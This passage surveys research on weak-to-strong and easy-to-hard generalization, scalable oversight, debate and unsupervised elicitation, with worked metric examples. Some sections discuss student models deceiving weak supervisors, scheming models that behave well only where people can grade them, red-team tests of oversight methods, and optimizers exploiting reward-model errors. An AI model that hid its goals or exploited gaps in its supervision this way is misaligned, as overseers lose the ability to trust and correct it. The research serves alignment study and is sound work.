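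Questions that are easy for a small model may not be easy for a person. As a rough substitute for human judgment, the team had GPT-4 pick the easier question in each of many pairs. In preliminary results, students trained on the questions it rated easiest generalized very well to hard ones. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model. If the ratings are noisy, some of the "easy" training questions were actually hard, which makes the generalization look better than it should.

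Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied the question at the same time and in more depth in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using public datasets and open models. They used six measures of difficulty for humans, including school grade, expert ratings and number of reasoning steps, and one model-based measure. Because the measures correlated only weakly with one another, a result that holds for all of them is more convincing than one based on a single measure.

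Their metric, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), compares three versions of one model on hard questions:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

"Easy" and "Hard" are the large model's accuracies after learning from easy or hard examples with correct labels, and "Unsupervised" is its accuracy when asked without any such training. PGR would use a weaker model's accuracy in place of "Unsupervised". Suppose a small model scores 50%, and the large model scores 60% unsupervised, 66% after easy examples, and 68% after hard ones. SGR is (66 − 60)/(68 − 60), or 75%, while a PGR calculated from the same scores would be (66 − 50)/(68 − 50), or 89%. SGR is the stricter measure here because it excludes what the large model can do without supervision.

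With eight or ten examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B had an SGR between 70% and 100% on science, trivia and mathematics questions. On the two science datasets, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Finetuning gave similar results except on GSM8K, where easy problems seemed less helpful for solving hard ones. On high-school and college questions, SGR was near 100% for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

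These results look much better than OpenAI's on chess. One possible reason is that OpenAI used far more training examples. Ten examples in a prompt, or the 160 that Hase and colleagues used for finetuning, can do little more than show a model what kind of answer is wanted. Training on up to 50,000 easy chess puzzles can also teach a model to expect easy puzzles, and OpenAI's models did improve on easy puzzles at the expense of hard ones. If so, easy examples help with elicitation, but too many may hinder it.

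The benefit also shrinks as the examples get easier. On college science questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones. Even third-grade examples helped, but a human supervising a superhuman system might face a wider gap. Hase and colleagues noted that people know the answers to all their test questions, and that some of the questions may have been in the models' pretraining text. The models could have answered any such questions from memory instead of generalizing from the easier examples.

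Easy-to-hard methods can also train a model to evaluate solutions instead of producing them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes training reward models on easy problems and then using them to evaluate a language model's solutions to harder ones. Some of these models score the final answer, others score every step, and a third type combines the two. The idea is that an evaluator may remain reliable on problems somewhat harder than its human supervisors could label.

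The evaluator's scores can be used to train a solver with reinforcement learning or to choose among finished solutions. Weighted voting, for example, adds the scores of solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions give 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, then 15 wins by 1.7 to 0.7, although a majority vote would have chosen 12. This is close to the intended use of weak-to-strong generalization, in which people would elicit a model's judgment and apply it to another system's work. The two also share a weakness, because a solver trained against the evaluator may find hard problems on which the evaluator is wrong.

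### From supervising superhuman models to cheaper training

In OpenAI's experiments, small models represented human supervisors. In some of the later papers, a small model replaces human supervisors because labels from people are expensive. The experiments can look identical, but they address different questions. Someone who wants to save money on labels can check the results against a few correct ones or mix correct labels into the training data, but neither is possible for someone supervising a system beyond human judgment.

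*Vision Superalignment* moved furthest from the original question. It opens with the problem of controlling superhuman AI, but most of its tables show that an old, small network can help train a better one when correct labels are also available, which is useful to a company that already has the old network. Li and colleagues withheld correct labels from the student, as OpenAI had, but they presented weak supervision partly as a way to reduce human evaluators' workload and recommended their method partly because it needs less computation.

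Hase and colleagues' easy-to-hard work began with the problem of supervising models whose answers are hard to assess, and concluded that this may be easier than people thought. They also calculated when easy data are a better use of a labeling budget. If labeling a hard question costs twice as much as labeling an easy one, training on easy questions more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard tests for the same budget. If hard questions are also twice as likely to be mislabeled, easy data were better on their science questions once error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones. These calculations matter for fields such as medicine and law, where experts can label hard cases at a price, but they don't apply where no expert could label the hard cases.

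Yang and colleagues kept closer to OpenAI's conditions by giving the student no correct answers, though their stated goal was to strengthen AI reasoning as well as to supervise it. A model's reasoning can improve without better supervision, as when it solves more problems but nobody can tell which of its solutions to trust. Two other papers kept most clearly to the original question. Liu and Alahi asked what happens as the gap in ability between the student and its supervisors grows, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* asked how to evaluate work that is too hard for people to label.

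## Objections to the analogy and the answers to them

Results from a small language model supervising GPT-4 may not hold for humans supervising a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues named two differences between these cases that could make their results look too good, and other researchers soon added objections. Most of these critics accepted the experiment and questioned only how much hope to draw from it. One comment under the forum post about the work reads "Good paper - even if it shows that the problem is hard!" The response closest to outright rejection came from a commenter considering models that deliberately undermine their supervision.

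### People may be easier to copy than small models

A superhuman model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the outputs of small language models. Burns and colleagues called this difference imitation saliency and warned that it could inflate their results. Their larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but that may be because those errors were unfamiliar.

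They tested an extreme case by adding two sentences to every question: "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The word "correct" became "incorrect" whenever the supervisor's label was negative, so a student could match every label by repeating one word. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) collapsed:

| Training method | PGR on the original questions | PGR with the supervisor's answer added |
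|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss produced real gains on several tasks, but its average effect is within the margin of error of zero. This is likely because the student learns to repeat the supervisor's answers in the first few training steps, and the loss then reinforces them.

Human errors will not be spelled out in the prompt, so to copy them a model would have to predict a reviewer's mistakes about a program, which may be harder than judging the program. But it only needs a rough rule that matches most reviewers most of the time. The difficulty of copying people lies somewhere between the two columns of the table, and no experiment with small supervisors can show where.

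One reply is that a model that can predict human mistakes can also identify them as mistakes. A commenter on the forum post suggested having the student predict two scores for each answer, the one its supervisor would give and the one the answer deserves. A model that predicts human judgments well should predict that flattery raises the first score but not the second. However, nobody has labels for the second score. The commenter proposed using the model to ask people whether they consider flattery a valid way to improve an answer, which would work for tricks that people can understand once someone points them out.

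### What the student has already read

Burns and colleagues called the other difference pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text very probably includes simple science questions much like those in the SciQ dataset, along with people's answers. The student model has therefore already been trained on good examples of the task, and the weak labels may only have to bring out what it learned. Nobody will have written down examples of superhuman work, so a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to bring out.

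The paper's prompting experiments show how easy the language tasks were for the largest models. On seven of the tasks, the researchers described the question in a sentence or two and asked for a 1 or a 0, giving either no examples or five correctly labeled ones. Most models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with size, and for the largest models five examples worked about as well as finetuning on many of the tasks.

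A reader of the paper reasoned that if five examples close most of the gap, the model hardly needs finetuning, and the supervisor is only drawing out knowledge that is already there. The reader took this as a sign that leakage explained much of the result. Burns and colleagues would agree that the supervisor draws out existing knowledge, since elicitation was their goal. The dispute is about whether elicitation will be this easy when the knowledge did not come from human text. Even on these tasks, five examples with weak labels worked less well than five with correct labels, so elicitation was not automatic.

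The chess results are a bigger problem. Larger base models solved more puzzles without finetuning, and some students with much weaker supervisors did worse after finetuning than before it. PGR does not show this loss. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the ceiling model 60%, and the base model 35% before finetuning. A student that solves 30% has a PGR of 25%, which looks like a modest success, although finetuning on the weak labels lowered its accuracy by five percentage points. Hase and colleagues' measure, which subtracts the base model's accuracy, would be negative here.

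Burns and colleagues answered the leakage objection with an image experiment, in which DINO models recovered about half of the gap despite having learned without labels. These models also could not have been prompted for an answer, so the result is good evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model has never seen anyone express. It is weaker evidence about superhuman judgments, because safe and unsafe plans may not form natural groups as photographs of dogs and wolves do, even when unlabeled. Burns and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept and asked for more systematic work.

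"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also conjectures, but does not test, that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, methods that rely on prompting will look better in today's experiments than they will on superhuman models.

### Students that mislead their supervisors

So far the student has only been a poor learner. It might instead give good answers where its supervisor can check them and bad ones elsewhere. Burns and colleagues dealt with this possibility by assuming it away, which they said openly in an appendix. It lists six things that their alignment plan takes for granted:

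- Base models will be highly intelligent but will have no long-term goals, so they will not merely pretend to be aligned.
- The judgments that people elicit will withstand optimization, or the plan will need only a little of it.
- Some concept that is enough for alignment, such as honesty, will come naturally to the model. It will also extend to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does.
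- AI will advance gradually enough for people to use somewhat superhuman models before much stronger ones arrive.
- Moderately superhuman models will be able to automate alignment research, so the gap between supervisor and student might be no more than a factor of 10,000 in effective computing power.
- Nobody will have to settle hard philosophical questions about human values before building an automated researcher that avoids catastrophe.

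The authors wanted researchers to test these assumptions, make them true, or prepare for their failure, and did not claim that they are true. The assumption about base models matters most, because without it a high score on questions with known answers is little evidence of how the model behaves on questions without known answers.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for a related effect in models available at the time. (Their work is unrelated to the mathematics experiments by Yang, Ma and Liu.) A small model taught a larger one to tell harmless replies from harmful ones. In some runs, the researchers added a competing goal, either by rewarding the student directly for harmful predictions or by also training it on data about helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

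The competing goal made the student get some examples wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The group's deception score is the share of these errors that occur on examples known to the strong model but not to the weak one. An example counts as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. If the competing goal causes 100 errors and 30 are on such examples, the score is 0.3.

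In the reward modeling tests, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. They rose as the gap in ability between student and supervisor widened. Part of that rise occurs simply because a stronger student knows the answers to more examples that its supervisor doesn't know. But with GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of such examples.

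"Super(ficial)-alignment" concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive, but a simpler explanation also fits. On examples unfamiliar to the supervisor, its labels are often wrong or close to 50%, so they train the student only weakly toward the harmless reply. A competing goal will override the labels on those examples first, even if the student has no information about which examples they are. Training only on correct, confident labels did not lower the deception scores. The simpler explanation predicts this too, because the filter removes all labels on the unfamiliar examples and leaves nothing to oppose the competing goal there. Adding an intermediate model between the supervisor and the final student, Mistral-7B, partly reduced the scores.

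The group acknowledged a similar ambiguity in tests without a competing goal, where it could not distinguish active deception from the effect of bad labels. The finding matters under either explanation because, when training involves competing goals, much of the damage occurs where the supervisor cannot see it.

A student that schemes, meaning one that hides its own goals, needs a harsher test. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a December 2023 post by Ansh Radhakrishnan with Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, describes one. A red team trains copies of the strong model to undermine a supervision method, and a blue team has to show that the method still works on those copies.

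The test is hard to apply fairly. Some weak-to-strong methods read a model's activations, so the red team would have to be allowed to rearrange them, probably far more thoroughly than a real scheming model could. Radhakrishnan thought the test too strict for such methods. He also saw that it conflicts with the hope behind the approach, which is to learn how training shapes a model and rely on that. He was unsure how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, but he did not consider this fatal.

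A commenter on the post was more pessimistic, expecting that no weak-to-strong method could ever pass but that some forms of scalable oversight would. The commenter therefore preferred to rely on scalable oversight against models that misbehave whenever they think nobody can evaluate the result. This is an objection to using weak-to-strong generalization as a defense against scheming, and the approach might still help with models that are merely hard to supervise.

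### Optimizing against the judge

OpenAI's preference experiment did not train a chat model against the reward model, a step in which rare errors can matter more than accuracy on a fixed test suggests. Suppose a reward model judges 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly but gives a perfect score to the other one, which is bad. Its accuracy on a fixed test is 99.9%. If an optimizer tries 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, about ten of them will be bad answers with perfect scores, and it may well keep one of those.

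The second assumption in the paper's appendix concerns optimization pressure, which the experiments did not test. Leike acknowledged this gap in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about how the paper fitted into OpenAI's plans. Many of his ideas for using the method involve a strong reward model, and he noted that the team had not studied how well such a model withstands optimization.

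The closest test came from Anthropic, where both he and Burns later worked. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on labels that a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 had produced without any supervisor. They then trained two chat assistants with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning each, one against this reward model and the other against a reward model built from Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

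The two assistants did about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code, and it learned chat 2.5 times as fast. An elicited judge can therefore remain useful even when an assistant is trained extensively against it. But the researchers graded both assistants with a third reward model, so an error that all of these models share would not have shown up. The judge had also learned from labels its own model had produced, not from a weak supervisor's, and humans could still evaluate the answers.

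### Helping the supervisor instead

If scalable oversight works well enough, researchers don't need to rely on a student doing better than its labels. In his post, Radhakrishnan treats scalable oversight and weak-to-strong methods as different solutions to the same problem, since scalable oversight improves the labels while weak-to-strong methods get more out of existing ones. He wanted researchers to combine them freely and to compare any method of one kind with the best of the other.

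He thought this had rarely happened for a practical reason. In 2023, only the strongest models could follow instructions well enough to take part in a debate or critique an answer, so the supervisor could not be much weaker than the student. OpenAI's experiment had a very large gap between the two, but a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 could not have used a critique.

One of his suggestions is to have a model criticize two replies before a person chooses between them and states how confident they are. A reward model would then train on only the confident choices, or on all of them with a confidence loss. He also suggested having a person split a task among several copies of a weaker model, then training a stronger model on their combined answers with some random errors added, so that it doesn't just learn to simulate the group. There is some evidence against this second suggestion, because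 OpenAI had already tried adding random errors and found that they made imitation harder without making students more accurate.

Radhakrishnan also questioned whether the labels have to be weak. People can grade some difficult work, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols. He suspected that cryptography is no easier than alignment research, and that people are better at judging it only because they have worked on it longer. It might be easier to train a model on hard subjects with reliable grades and hope that the skill carries over to alignment than to hope that the model generalizes from bad labels. He admitted that this is far from guaranteed. A scheming model could also recognize which subjects people can grade and behave well only on those.

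The forum post *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* observes that people use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" in two ways. Some use it for the experimental setup in which a small model supervises a large one. If scalable oversight means any method for humans to supervise superhuman models, researchers can use this setup to study that problem and test debate as well as a confidence loss. Others use the term for methods that improve how the large model generalizes. Someone can reject those methods and still find the setup useful. Burns and colleagues had proposed both uses, and wrote that researchers could use their setup to compare scalable oversight with generalization.

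Leike, who co-led the team that proposed weak-to-strong generalization, wanted to combine it with scalable oversight rather than depend on it alone. For example, people could compare answers with the help of an AI assistant, and developers could then use a weak-to-strong method to train a reward model on those choices. Alternatively, developers could train a system with scalable oversight alone and keep the weak-to-strong reward model as an independent check on it, which was the kind of use he preferred. He called relying on generalization for work that nobody can evaluate a "leap of faith" and wrote that he was not a fan of it. A superhuman model would probably know when people were taking that leap, he argued, which makes it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us."

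Weak-to-strong generalization would be one of many checks on whether a model is truthful. The model's answers should agree with its answers to rewordings of the same question, with its criticisms of its own work, with what researchers find inside it, and with the answers of a copy trained on human labels by a weak-to-strong method. A model that passes all of these checks is either truthful or lying with extraordinary consistency. Leike hoped to add checks until lying that consistently would take more ability than the model has.

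He also roughly estimated how much each approach could contribute toward the target, a model with about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level one, or four orders of magnitude more. Weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude even without added methods. Another one or two might come from judging work being easier than doing it, and scalable oversight would have to supply the remaining one or two. Some data from the InstructGPT work supported the second estimate, since contractors could evaluate answers at a level that corresponded to 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute than the level at which they could write them. He called the target of four orders of magnitude an educated guess, and he put superintelligence at more than ten.

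In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether help makes a weak judge better. They replaced the human judge with a language model weaker than the models it judged, much as OpenAI had replaced the human labeler. They compared three arrangements. In debate, two strong models try to convince the judge of opposing answers. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. In the baseline, the judge answers alone.

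According to the online tutorial *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, research in 2024 and 2025 found that debate helped only sometimes, depending on the structure of the task. The tutorial also points to a January 2025 paper, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that combines a debate protocol with weak-to-strong training, as Leike and Radhakrishnan had proposed. Scalable oversight has its own assumptions, since splitting up a task only helps if the parts are small enough to check and add up to the whole.

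### Leaving out the weak teacher

If the student model already has the information needed to answer correctly, training it on bad labels may do more harm than good. Wen and colleagues' 2025 method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model generate its own labels for a dataset. It searches for the most coherent set of labels, on the theory that labels based on one clear concept are easy to predict from one another.

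The score for a set of labels $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labeled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ given all the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

A model might have to label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Consistency requires exactly one "true" in each opposing pair, which leaves four possible labelings. Two of these follow no single idea of harm. The other two do, but one of them rates lying and cheating as more harmless than honesty and correct code, and a model trained on a large amount of human text assigns that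 one a lower probability.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so the method searches for one that scores well. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier examples and correct them. When the researchers started a search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

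The model then trains on its own labels. The table shows its accuracy on test questions next to the same model trained on labels from other sources. CCS is the consistency method that Burns developed before he joined OpenAI, and GPT-4o is a chat model from OpenAI:

| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
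| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

In the third row, each pair's human label comes from one annotator, while the test answer is the majority vote of four. In the other rows, the last column uses the correct labels. The results surprised Wen and colleagues, who suspected they had accidentally trained on the answers. They repeated the work with the labels deleted from the file, and one of them reproduced the findings with different code and a different model.

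The blog task is a small version of the problem OpenAI had wanted to study, since language models are much better at it than people. Five annotators got about 60% of the test pairs right. On the 48 pairs the researchers used as examples for the model, the annotators' labels were only 53.8% accurate, and prompting the model with those labels failed to bring out what it could do. Real human supervision was worse than none in this case, but the result doesn't show that the model was copying human errors, because labels that close to chance contain very little information.

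Pretraining leakage could have affected all of these results. The benchmarks are public, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether the Llama models they used had been pretrained on them. They replied that the data for their Claude assistant were certainly not in Claude's pretraining text.

Wen and colleagues also demonstrated a limit of their method, ICM. They built a dataset of poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing about poetry in general suggests that preference. Even a weak supervisor who liked the sun would have done better, since their labels would have hinted at it. A method without labels has to get the goal from the task description, so Wen and colleagues kept people in the process to write the principles that a model should apply and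 to check that it interprets them as intended. They described their work as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, which two of them, Burns and Leike, had helped to found.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can match training on correct labels. Models this large can fit any small set of labels in countless ways, so training needs another criterion for choosing among them. Coherence optimization selects the behavior that is most probable as a whole under the pretrained model. According to the theory, the pretrained model is the best available guide for this choice because it has learned from the largest sample of data anyone has.

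The most coherent answer can be false. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual benchmarks overstate how well these methods work, because truth is the most prominent pattern in the benchmark data. They built datasets in which something else stands out. In one, the model must pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two candidates, and a character in the prompt agrees with one of them at random. In another, it must judge whether politicians' statements are accurate, and political leaning turned out to be more prominent to the model than accuracy. Most methods found the prominent pattern, regardless of the task given in the prompt.

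The group also varied the mix of training examples. Some methods, like OpenAI's confidence loss, are designed for about as many true examples as false ones. But a dataset for detecting malicious computer commands will contain almost entirely safe ones, so the group tested datasets that were 99% and 100% safe.

No method did reliably well on these problems, including training on easy questions with correct labels. Combining the two approaches helped only in part. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself. They used a related method that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples, reads its own labels in a prompt, and labels again. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM. Their results suggest that researchers should not give up on labels altogether, but they do not show that the labels should come from a weak teacher. Anthropic's 2026 experiment did use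 a weak teacher, and several of the agents' best methods combined weak labels with the strong model's own judgments.

### Questions with no answer key

Canavan and colleagues' third challenge mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. The methods they tested did significantly worse on this mixture than on ordinary data. This is a problem for anyone who plans to trust a model's confident answers and set the others aside.

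A reader of the OpenAI paper raised a larger version of this difficulty in 2023. Burns and colleagues assumed that people need not solve hard philosophical questions about values before they align an automated researcher. The reader objected that the automated researcher would probably have to solve them itself. Solving them would be an especially difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization, and the reader did not see how anyone would know whether it had succeeded. People can't grade the answers, they disagree about what a good answer would look like, and there is no easier version with an agreed solution to train on.

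One reply was that the automated researcher might not have to settle what AI systems should value if people used it only for uncontroversial purposes, such as extending life and making money. But this would narrow OpenAI's plan, which was for the researcher to work out how to align systems far more capable than itself. People would still have to decide what those systems should value.
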